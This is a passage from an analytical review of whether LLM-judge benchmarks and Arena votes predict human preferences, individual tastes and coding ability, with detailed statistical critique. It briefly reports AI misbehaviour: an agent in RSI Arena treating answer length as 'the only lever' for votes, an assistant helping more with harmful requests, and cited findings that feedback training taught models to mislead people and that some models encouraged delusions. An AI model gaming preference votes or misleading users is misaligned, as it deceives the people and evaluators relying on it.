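Position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the pair, is simpler to correct. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites several studies that found it. When a judge sees each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard's does, any bonus for coming first goes to each model once and cancels out. But the two verdicts on a close pair often contradict each other, and then they don't show which answer is better.

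Self-preference is the hardest of the three to measure, because a judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline to separate the two. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and prefers another model's equally wrong answer 35% of the time. Only the five-point difference counts as self-preference, and the other 35 points are ordinary error on hard questions.

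*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality, using AI judges to decide which answers count as equal. This cost about $78, whereas human annotation would have cost at least $5,000. However, any preference the AI judges share could affect which answers they rate as equal.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections rather than generated text, to remove the influence of style. When the judges were not told whose selection they were grading, self-preference gave way to a small bias against their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

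Hiding the author's name should therefore remove part of the bias, but the judge can still see a story's style, which this experiment left out by design. The bias may also extend beyond a judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, or models that behaved like them. This matters for EQ-Bench, where a version of Claude grades stories by models that include other versions of Claude.

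### Which remedies work?

Using several judges is a popular remedy, and Mazur's benchmark used seven, but it helps only to the extent that the judges' errors are independent. If the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.5, averaging seven judges removes 43% of the error variance, and no number of judges can remove more than half. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* likewise notes that neither reversing the order of answers nor reporting agreement between judges reveals a bias that all the judges share.

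Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each text ten times against a detailed rubric. The cost rose from about $1.30 to $13, but the correlation with experts across models stayed at 0.89.

Tree-of-Writing, a grading method tested by its own developers, fixes the weight of each criterion before grading instead of letting the judge weigh the criteria as it goes. This made the weighting much more stable from one run to the next, and the method gave lower marks to texts after every kind of deliberate damage. The correlation with experts rose from 0.89 to 0.93, but the comparison covered only nine models, so the gain could be chance.

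Giving the judge a human-written text for comparison improved its agreement with experts in four of six combinations of judge and method. But in one of the other two, where Gemini 2.0 Flash graded without a detailed rubric, the reference text lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.16.

Asking an AI judge for each mark separately may make one impression less likely to affect every mark. Tutone and colleagues first asked Llama for all 11 marks at once, but preliminary tests suggested that the marks were too closely correlated, so they switched to asking for each mark in a fresh conversation. The final marks were still a poor guide to readers' opinions.

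A more detailed rubric can help only if words can convey the criterion to the judge. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 1,270 criteria, most of them for judging creative and professional writing. One model labelled texts according to a criterion. A second model read the labelled texts and wrote down a rule to explain the labels. The researchers then applied that rule to new texts and checked whether it produced the same labels as the original criterion.

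For 321 criteria, such as whether a joke has a set-up and a punchline, this already worked about as well as the method allows. For another 884, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent, it worked better with more capable models. For the remaining 65, results levelled off at a low level. These criteria were often about identity and social groups, such as a comic voice, and were more common in humour than in fiction.

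These results are fairly encouraging for rubrics that grade stories, although two models can interpret a criterion in the same way and still apply it differently from an expert. For the 65 criteria that levelled off, adding labelled examples to the instructions made almost no difference. People often agree about such criteria. For instance, trained annotators who identified the target of dark-humour memes reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72. A benchmark that depends on these criteria would still need human graders.

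## Do open-ended scores predict which models people prefer?

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard to predict what most people like, which an AI judge could do even with poor literary taste. The apparent accuracy of such a benchmark depends heavily on which models researchers compare.

### Four sizes of one model

An early study, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), compared people's preferences with ordinary test scores. The researchers paid 2,104 people to compare answers from Meta's Llama 2 Chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, on prompts ranging from factual questions to brainstorming. At least three people rated each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. The researchers also ran the models on 160 standard tests, most of which had answer keys.

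Most of the tests correlated strongly with most of the human ratings. The main exceptions were prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, where models with higher test scores tended to get worse ratings from people.

However, the study covered only four models, which differed mainly in size (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters). A test that ranked four models at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the whole human ranking, so about seven of 160 such tests would match it by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues found three dimensions behind their correlations, but four models can never produce more than three. They warn readers not to make too much of their predictions. The study mostly shows that people preferred the larger Llama 2 models, which also did better on tests.

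### Ten models from one base

Huang and colleagues controlled for model size and generation. In their project, RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model into an assistant. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Each agent ran on a different model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and chose its own data and training methods. The agents had up to six days in autumn 2026.

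People then compared the ten assistants without knowing which was which, some at a conference on language models in San Francisco and others online. The ratings use 795 of their votes. Of the questions that could be classified, about 12% asked for advice, 7% asked for writing, and more than half asked for analysis, explanations, facts or maths.

The researchers also ran 20 benchmarks. These are some of the rank correlations with the voters' ratings, before style control:

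| Benchmark | Content | Grading | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | difficult requests from real users | AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | hard prompts from Arena's visitors | AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | automatic | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | automatic | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | competition maths | automatic | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | competition maths | automatic | −0.30 |

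The rankings from the two benchmarks of open-ended requests matched the voters' rankings most closely. Every assistant's rank on WildBench was within one place of its rank among voters. Differences in model size or generation cannot explain this, since all ten assistants were built on the same base model.

Benchmark scores may agree with people's votes partly because voters and AI judges both favor long, formatted answers. The published scores correlate with style-controlled ratings at 0.88 for WildBench and about 0.70 for Arena-Hard. This shared preference may therefore explain some of Arena-Hard's agreement with voters but little of WildBench's.

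The low correlations for competition maths are less informative than they look, because most of the assistants could solve few of the 30 AIME problems. Eight of the ten scored below 12%, and three of those scored zero, so the test barely separated them. The assistant trained by Muse Spark scored 67% but came only eighth in the style-controlled ratings. Without that assistant, the AIME correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.45.

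Huang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks and votes measure different things. Most benchmarks test one skill and require an answer in a fixed format, whereas people judge whole answers to their own questions. Reasoning at length before a brief final answer can raise a model's benchmark score but lose it votes. The Muse-trained assistant fits this account, since the agent that trained it used long worked solutions. But the voting site also capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. In 8.6% of this assistant's answers, the reasoning used up the limit and the site had to ask for a final answer, so the cap may have caused some of the lost votes.

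With ten models, the margins of error are wide, and a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The researchers' summary of 12 capability benchmarks correlated with the votes at 0.73, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The interval for WildBench is about 0.8 to 0.99, but its correlation was the highest of 20 and is therefore probably somewhat too high. People who attend a conference on language models may also have unusual preferences.

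### Length and layout

The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in RSI Arena. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

A bias towards length does not explain all of this. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last, and about a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters, which is seldom enough for a useful reply. By the style-control estimates, an answer that was longer by one typical unit of variation would win about 54% of votes in an otherwise even contest, though this estimate was uncertain enough to include no effect. A similar advantage in list items would win 57%, and in bold text 56%.

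In the project's second round of voting, the same calculation gave 60% for length and no effect for bold text. Arena's published weights from 2024 imply 56% for length and almost nothing for lists or bold. So the effect of length is fairly consistent across the three sets of votes, but the effects of layout vary.

Without style control, voters in the first round rated NVIDIA's own assistant 21 points above the one GPT-6 Astra trained from the same base. With style control, the two were level. They were also about level after the second round, but NVIDIA's assistant won 39 of their 65 direct contests and the Astra-trained one won 18. The unadjusted ratings are more useful to a developer who wants to know which assistant people will choose, because users see the answers with their length and layout intact.

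### Can a benchmark detect an improvement?

In the second stage of the project, each agent received the records of its assistant's 213 to 276 contests and had three more days to improve the assistant. People then cast new votes comparing the updated assistants. NVIDIA's assistant stayed the same, so the researchers measured the others' progress by their style-controlled gap to it. Eight of the ten narrowed that gap.

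Benchmark scores changed much less. The researchers summarise them as the percentage of the gap between the base model's scores and those of NVIDIA's assistant that an assistant has closed. The median change in this measure was two percentage points, and changes in it had a correlation of −0.19 with changes in the human ratings.

Two assistants illustrate the mismatch. The one trained by DeepSeek gained 172 rating points but only four points on benchmarks, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points and lost 18 points on benchmarks. Much of that loss came from formatting. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line the scoring program looks for, compared with 80 before. This assistant also gave far more help with harmful requests, which few voters would discover by asking ordinary questions.

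These results do not establish that preference and capability are unrelated. Eight of the ten assistants' benchmark scores changed by four points or less, which left little change to correlate with preference ratings. Judging by the published margins of error, sampling error also accounts for roughly a third of the variance in the rating changes. With ten models, a correlation of −0.19 is compatible with a true value between about −0.7 and 0.5.

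WildBench was better at ranking the assistants than at detecting their progress. Its scores still correlated with the style-controlled ratings at 0.79 in the second stage. But going by the published figures, changes in its scores correlated with changes in the ratings at only 0.26, and the result for Arena-Hard was about the same. This is a problem for developers who use such a benchmark to compare this week's version of a model with last week's, since the differences are usually small.

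Answer length does not explain all the gains in the ratings. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" and trained its assistant to write more. But the assistant trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers about as long as before, and the one trained by Astra stayed level with NVIDIA's even though its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

### Why Arena-Hard's agreement with Arena fell

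Reported agreement with human preferences can vary even for a single benchmark, as it does for Arena-Hard. The abstract of Li and colleagues' 2024 paper reports a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings, but their main comparison of 20 models gives a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.80 means they agree on 90% of pairs.

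*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. The study tested 22 newer models on a later version of Arena-Hard, which adds 250 creative writing prompts to 500 on subjects such as software and maths. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average Kendall correlation with Arena was 0.48, which is equivalent to agreeing on 74% of pairs of models, compared with 50% for guessing.

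The study mainly examined the choice of baseline model, or anchor. The correlation with Arena ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst anchor. It beat all the others on about two-thirds of the prompts, and those prompts give little information about which of the other models is better. Anchors from the middle of the ranking generally worked best.

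But a poor anchor cannot explain most of the fall from 0.80. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had five judges compare every model directly with every other, which requires no anchor, and the correlations with Arena were still only 0.33 to 0.51. The rankings that one judge, DeepSeek-V3, produced with different anchors agreed with its ranking from the full set of comparisons at 0.90 on average. This suggests that the judge was fairly consistent but had different preferences from voters.

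A narrower range of models is probably part of the explanation. The models in Li and colleagues' charts run from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2, while the later study covers mostly strong models of similar age. Suppose the later study's models had about 30% of the earlier models' spread in quality, and the benchmark's errors stayed the same size. Under the usual assumption of bell-shaped distributions, the narrower spread alone would reduce a Kendall correlation of 0.80 to about 0.48. Nobody has measured the two spreads on a common scale, so this calculation shows only that range could account for the whole difference.

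The two studies also used different judges, prompts and human rankings. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, whereas the later study used openly available models. The 2024 comparison used Arena's English votes from before style control existed, while the later one used the general text leaderboard, which by then applied style control by default.

The results from RSI Arena fit the explanation based on range. Arena-Hard did well there, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, on assistants that differed by as much as 365 rating points. Arena-Hard may have too few prompts to distinguish models close in quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% to 45% advantage between two models takes 617 prompts on which the two models' results against the anchor differ. With o3 as the anchor, that means about 1,370 prompts in total, and Arena-Hard has 750.

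### Does one ranking describe individual voters?

So far, "what people prefer" has meant the combined votes of a crowd. But a nurse who wants career advice may prefer a different model from the crowd's favourite.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times on Arena. They ranked up to 20 models from each person's votes and correlated each person's ranking with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo, the rating system from chess. In Elo, every model starts with the same rating, and each contest moves some points from the loser to the winner.

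Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users. However, they test the correlations against zero, which is the wrong comparison for this claim. Even if all 115 people had identical tastes, their individual rankings would differ from the overall one by chance because each is based on so few votes.

A rough calculation shows by how much. The average voter submitted 59 queries. If each led to one vote between two of the 20 models, every model took part in about six contests. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard error of a strength after $n$ even contests is about

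$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For six contests this is 0.82 units, or 142 points on Arena's scale. Suppose the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points. The expected correlation between one person's ratings and the true ones is then

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 142^2}} = 0.58$$

The expected figure for someone with only 25 votes is 0.41. Most of the 115 voters probably cast fewer than the average of 59 votes, since a few very active people pull that average up. The observed 0.43 is therefore close to what we would expect if all the voters had identical tastes. If the true standard deviation were 150 points, the expected figure for the average voter would be 0.73, which would leave more room for real differences in taste.

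The Bradley-Terry figure of 0.04 needs another explanation, because it comes from the same votes as the Elo figure of 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo hides disagreement by smoothing each person's ratings towards the overall ranking. But Elo starts every model at the same rating and uses only that person's votes, so the overall ranking cannot influence the result. The agreement in the Elo ratings must come from the votes.

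More likely, the Bradley-Terry estimates broke down because there were too few votes. If a model wins all three of its contests, no finite strength fits best, because a higher one always fits slightly better. The software may then return a huge number, and the order of several unbeaten models becomes arbitrary. Elo avoids this problem, although its ratings depend on the order of the contests.

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each person's ratings from the topics and style of their questions. For Elo, their predictions had 35% less error than predicting the average ratings for everyone. This is only weak evidence of stable personal preferences, because the test group had just 18 people and the researchers chose the design of their prediction program by its results on the same 18. A cleaner test would divide each person's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other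 better than the crowd's ranking does.

### Groups that disagree

Groups cast more votes than individuals, so differences between groups should be easier to detect. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models and fitted separate rankings by language and type of task. Rankings for single languages had far wider gaps between models than the overall ranking, and fitted the votes in that language much better. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking combines votes from groups with coherent but conflicting preferences.

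Some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that a vote for A over B has a matching vote for B over A. But if all voters had the same tastes and A led B by 100 points, B would still win 36% of the contests. Those votes would cancel an equal number of A's, for a total of 72%. The Bradley-Terry model predicts cancelled votes whenever two language models are fairly close.

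Another problem is that the analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model, and tests each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. This makes large gaps and a good fit easy to get, for the same reason that a model with three wins out of three can get an enormous rating. Moondra and colleagues found smaller gaps in random groups of votes. That would answer this objection if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

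They also report that a set of five rankings "covers" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set predicts it with enough confidence. Two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps between models would therefore cover nearly every vote, even if neither described anyone's preferences.

Still, language probably makes some difference. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but last of 52 in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. If that result holds up, it may have more to do with Grok's command of those languages than with the tastes of their speakers. Either way, it would matter to someone choosing a model for Arabic speakers.

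A single ranking can also hide disagreement, however many votes there are. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with six models, *a* to *f*, and two populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups have more mixed tastes. The vote between any two models splits the same way in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the same ranking for each, with *a*, *b* and *c* on top.

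In the mixed population, everyone's favourite is among the top three models, so people who try only those three will find it. In the divided population, the top three are the models that 40% of people like least. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this: no more than $1/k$ of people should prefer any one model outside the top $k$ to every model in it. For the top three the limit is 33%, but 40% of the divided population prefer *f* to all three.

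It is unclear whether Arena's ranking breaks this rule in practice. Haghtalab and colleagues used Arena's data to simulate users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When users in each category largely agreed, the Bradley-Terry top five broke the rule, as did the top four in one case. They found no violations when users within a category differed widely. Real people also ask about more than one subject, so the same person may want one model for poems and another for tax questions.

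Close agreement with Arena therefore means that an open-ended benchmark predicts the majority's choice. Even a perfect match would not identify the best model for a large minority who prefer, say, short answers in plain prose.

### Do votes reward persuasiveness?

Some people suspect that Arena's ratings increasingly measure how convincing a model's answers are. On easy questions, the most convincing answer is usually the correct one. As questions get harder, voters have more trouble telling which answer is correct, and they could choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one.

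Some evidence supports this view. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people noticed fewer errors in confident answers and favoured flattery, and one in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people. Style control does not correct for these effects. Proponents also point out that several models released in 2025 had higher Arena ratings than earlier trends predicted, and that some of them were prone to encouraging users' delusions. This second argument is weak, because models that reason step by step arrived around the same time and could have raised the ratings by giving better answers.

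The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from the automatically marked tests in RSI Arena. Among models of the same size and generation, votes correlated at 0.77 with scores on graduate-level science questions and at 0.82 with scores on scientific programming. A confident tone doesn't raise a model's score on either test. These correlations would be hard to explain if votes rewarded only persuasiveness, unless training that makes a model more capable also makes it more persuasive. That is quite possible, so the result counts against the extreme version of the hypothesis but leaves open a milder one, in which persuasiveness decides close contests.

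The DeepSeek-trained assistant gained 172 points after learning to write longer answers, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 14.9% to 26.9%. The longer answers might have been more persuasive, but that would not explain the higher programming score. Huang and colleagues found no sign in the agents' recorded actions that any of them had tried to persuade voters. However, an agent could make a model more persuasive without intending to, by training it to imitate the answers that won.

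WildBench's close agreement with the votes doesn't help settle the question, because a confident tone may sway an AI judge as well as a person. To help settle it, researchers could take maths or science questions with known answers, write a confident and a hesitant version of both a right and a wrong solution, and ask people to choose between them without naming the models. The share of votes for confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones would measure the effect directly.

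## Do open-ended scores predict coding ability?

Voters in RSI Arena ranked ten assistants in much the same order as SciCode, a test of scientific programming. But all ten came from one base model, and SciCode is only one of many coding tests, which measure different things and often rank different models first.

### Three things called a coding score

Suppose an online shop's software refunds too much to customers who used a discount code. A visitor to Arena could describe the problem, ask two models what is probably wrong, and vote for the more helpful answer without testing either one. Arena (2026) keeps a separate ranking for coding questions, and by May 2026 that ranking had 1.15 million votes on 352 models.

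Voters seem to prefer different things in code than in chat. Arena found that people comparing edits to their own code tended to prefer shorter responses, though it cautions that better models may have written shorter ones. Visitors who ask for a website can try the finished page, so anything that makes it appealing and functional can win votes, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains.

A second kind of score comes from running the model's code on test cases, such as six orders with known refunds. Confident explanations and tidy code don't raise this score, and a mistake that affects only a kind of order not among the six goes unnoticed.

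Other benchmarks give an AI agent a project's entire codebase and a bug report, and the agent has to find and fix the bug without breaking anything else. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks from 12 open-source projects, and it still relies on tests to mark the result. The coding company Cognition designed FrontierCode to check whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders combine hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers that covers things like style and the project's conventions. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Some agent tasks are much larger. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each, such as rebuilding the version-control program git in another programming language.

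FrontierCode is therefore partly like the story benchmarks. Many different code changes could be acceptable, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says the benchmark measures "subtle human preferences" as well as code quality.

### EDIT-Bench and its weak correlations

In *EDIT-BENCH*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a test-based coding benchmark directly with Arena's votes. They built an extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor. A developer highlights some code, types an instruction, and chooses between two models' edits. The researchers collected 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users, then removed trivial, repetitive and untestable requests. That left 109 problems, which they translated to make a set of 540.

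The instructions are terse, such as "do not use R style, use python style" or just "remove", so the model has to work out the rest from the code. Five experienced programmers wrote the tests, and a model has one attempt to pass all the tests for a problem. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of 40 models, solved 64.8% of the problems.

Chi and colleagues then correlated these scores with three other rankings. One was Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several programming languages. A p-value is the probability that unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this far from zero. The last column recalculates it from the published correlation and number of models:

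| Compared with | Models | Correlation | 95% interval | Published p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, coding questions | 30 | 0.11 | −0.26 to 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Aider Polyglot | 17 | 0.24 | −0.27 to 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

The standard calculation converts a correlation $r$ between $n$ pairs of scores into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

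For Arena this gives a p-value of 0.59, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. With 30 models, a p-value of 0.01 would require a correlation of about 0.46. The SWE-bench figures are consistent with each other, but the figures in the other two pairs are not, so the paper probably contains a misprint or uses a different calculation that it doesn't describe.

The 0.11 also looks too low because the 40 models range from a small version of Google's Gemma to GPT-5, and such a wide range normally inflates agreement between tests. If the true figure for Arena is 0.46, votes on coding questions agree with EDIT-Bench better than either of the other coding tests does. This result is weak evidence until someone recalculates it from the scores.

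Chi and colleagues attribute EDIT-Bench's low agreement with Arena mainly to the content of the questions. Most coding questions on Arena contain no code, whereas every EDIT-Bench problem does. Arena also accepts free-form answers, while EDIT-Bench requires a finished file. This explanation is plausible for Arena, but SWE-bench and Aider Polyglot also include code in every problem, and they too correlate weakly with EDIT-Bench.

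EDIT-Bench itself may be part of the explanation. A model has to reproduce the entire file while changing only the highlighted part, and GPT-5 sometimes got details such as indentation wrong. At its default setting, GPT-5 did about as well as the smaller GPT-5 mini. Noise also matters, because translating a problem into five languages does not create five independent problems. With about 109 independent problems, a score of 60% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

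Developers using the extension chose the edit on the left 50.8% of the time, the one on the right 34.6%, and neither 14.6%. If the extension assigned the sides at random, appearing on the left had the same effect on votes as a 67-point lead in Arena's ratings.

### Coding tests disagree among themselves

No outside score can closely predict every coding test if the tests give conflicting results. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in code completion, in which a model fills in a missing part of a program. Its six task categories come from records of more than a billion completions and include using library functions correctly, understanding what a piece of code is for, and continuing an established pattern. Nine models attempted 50 tasks per category in each of six programming languages.

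Scores for understanding code correlated at 0.74 with scores for continuing patterns, but at only 0.16 with scores for using library functions. The average across all pairs of categories was 0.44, well below the median of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different subjects, although the models in Epoch's data varied more.

The low correlations may exaggerate how much the models' rankings differ between categories. Each correlation uses 54 scores per category, one for every combination of model and language, so it also reflects differences between languages. If the library tasks were unusually hard in C++, the correlation would fall even if the nine models ranked the same in both categories.

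Taken at face value, though, these figures set a firm limit. If $p$ tests have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ with one another, no outside score can have an average correlation with them higher than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(p-1)\bar{r}}{p}}$$

For DevBench this limit is the square root of 3.2/6, or 0.73. Only a score equivalent to the combined total of the six categories could reach it, and a writing score would presumably fall well short. A score could correlate more strongly with any one category, but a high correlation with one limits its correlation with others. For example, a score that correlated at 0.9 with using library functions could correlate at most at 0.57 with understanding code.

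Agent benchmarks also rank models differently. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives seven models' scores on four such benchmarks. Rank correlations between pairs of these benchmarks, calculated from those scores, range from 0.54 to 0.82. One model, SWE-1.7, came last on all four, and without it the correlations range from 0.26 to 0.71. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came second on three of the benchmarks but sixth on DeepSWE.

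Even a new version of the same benchmark can change how models rank. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1, and the company's own SWE-2 model dropped from third of six to last. GPT-6 Astra stayed second with 42.8%, far above Gemini 4 Argon's 26.3%. But Argon did better than Astra on FrontierCS 2, in which the key code is deleted from 48 published computer science projects and agents try to write something better. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports 26 passes for Argon and 22 for Astra.

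### Comparing writing and coding rankings in 2026

The most direct check is to take models that have both a writing rating and a coding result. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists the ten best models from a run of SWE-bench Verified that used the same agent software and instructions for every model. Eight of them can be matched with places in the creative writing ranking that Arena published on 22 November 2026, which covers 425 models:

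| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Coding rank | Place in writing | Writing rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 1 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 5 | 54 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 5 | 145 | 8 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 5 | 47 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 7 | 128 | 6 | 1 |
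| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8% | 8 | 132 | 7 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79 (0.78 after allowing for the three-way tie). That is high for eight models that were all among the best coders of their time, and chance alone would seldom produce it. Two of the models used different reasoning settings in the two rankings, so the match is imperfect. A score near 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points, so some of the models could easily swap places in the coding ranking.

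For newer models, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks 69 agents on real coding work that users bring to the site. It combines signals such as whether the agent completed the task, whether the user praised it or complained, and how reliably it ran commands. The nine models below appear in both rankings for 22 November. The first seven belong to the latest Claude and Gemini series, and each had the same reasoning setting in both:

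| Model | Place in writing | Writing rank | Place in coding | Coding rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 2 | below 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
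| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 142 | 8 | 65 | 9 | 1 |
| Beam 1.0 | 144 | 9 | 58 | 8 | 1 |

Two models that trail far behind in both rankings account for much of the apparent agreement. For all nine models, the squared rank differences add up to 40, and ρ is 1 − 240/720, or 0.67. Without those two, the squared differences for the remaining seven add up to 38, and ρ is 1 − 228/336, or 0.32.

The 0.32 correlation depends heavily on which models are included. Without Argon, it would be 0.77. Adding Meta's Muse Wonder, which came 12th in writing and 18th in coding (where it is listed under a slightly different name), would bring it to between 0.40 and 0.55, depending on whether Argon or Muse Wonder is the better coder. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

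The choice of models also affects the correlation in ways that are hard to predict, because all seven did well in writing. Five OpenAI models have entries in the top 15 for coding but not for writing. If voters rate those five below the other seven as writers, the correlation for all twelve is between 0.17 and 0.38, however those five rank among themselves in writing. Including them would therefore probably not reveal a strong link.

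Noise in the writing ratings could hide a stronger link, because the seven models are rated so closely that their order is partly luck. The first is 33 points ahead of the last, so the top-rated model would win 55% of votes against the lowest-rated. Fable 5.2's lead over Argon fell from nine points on Arena's list of 20 November to four points two days later. In March, the margin of error for the leading model in Arena's writing ranking was 18 points either way.

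Other features of the comparison could make the link look stronger than it is. The writing votes and the Coding Index both come from Arena's users, who may praise a coding agent for the same friendly manner that wins votes for a story. Anthropic's models also take the first three places in the Coding Index, which fits the "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found, so part of the link may come from one company's success at both writing and coding.

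Arena's overall text ranking predicts the newest models' order on the Coding Index no better than its writing ratings do. Among the same seven models, the overall ranking and the Coding Index have a correlation of 0.04. Fable 5.2 leads the Coding Index by 107 points but is eighth in Arena's overall ranking. But among the eight models from February, the overall ranking correlates with SWE-bench Verified at 0.90.

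### Choosing a coding model

Among the eight models from February, the model with the higher writing rating also scored higher on SWE-bench in 21 of the 25 pairs that did not tie on SWE-bench. Among the seven newest models, this was true of 13 of 21 pairs, not much better than chance. A writing rating can therefore help to tell a leading model from one far behind, but it is little help in choosing among the leaders, which is usually the harder choice.

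A low writing rating is weaker evidence of coding ability than a high one. The models at the top of the writing ranking are mostly recent flagships, and they tend to code well. But GPT-5.2 ranked 145th in writing and tied for fifth on SWE-bench Verified among all the models in the run. OpenAI's newer models also rank much higher for coding than for writing, so a buyer who excluded models with low writing ratings would have missed some of the best coding agents.

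Most models that a developer would consider have coding results, so there is seldom a reason to rely on a writing score. It is harder to decide which coding result to trust. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are three points apart in writing, which amounts to an even split of the votes. They are also close on FrontierCS 2, with 28 and 26 passes, but on FrontierCode 2.0 Opus scores 45.5% and Argon 26.3%. That difference matters a great deal to a team whose maintainers have to approve every change.

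## Do high scores on advice mean that people are better advised?

Advice benchmarks grade the reply, not what happens to the person who acts on it, because outcomes are hard to measure. A team can run a coding model's code the same afternoon, but the nurse who asked about the management job may not know for a year whether she got good advice, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out. Most of the evidence on whether good replies lead to good outcomes comes from medicine.

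### How HealthBench grades a reply

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 grading criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes a single reply.

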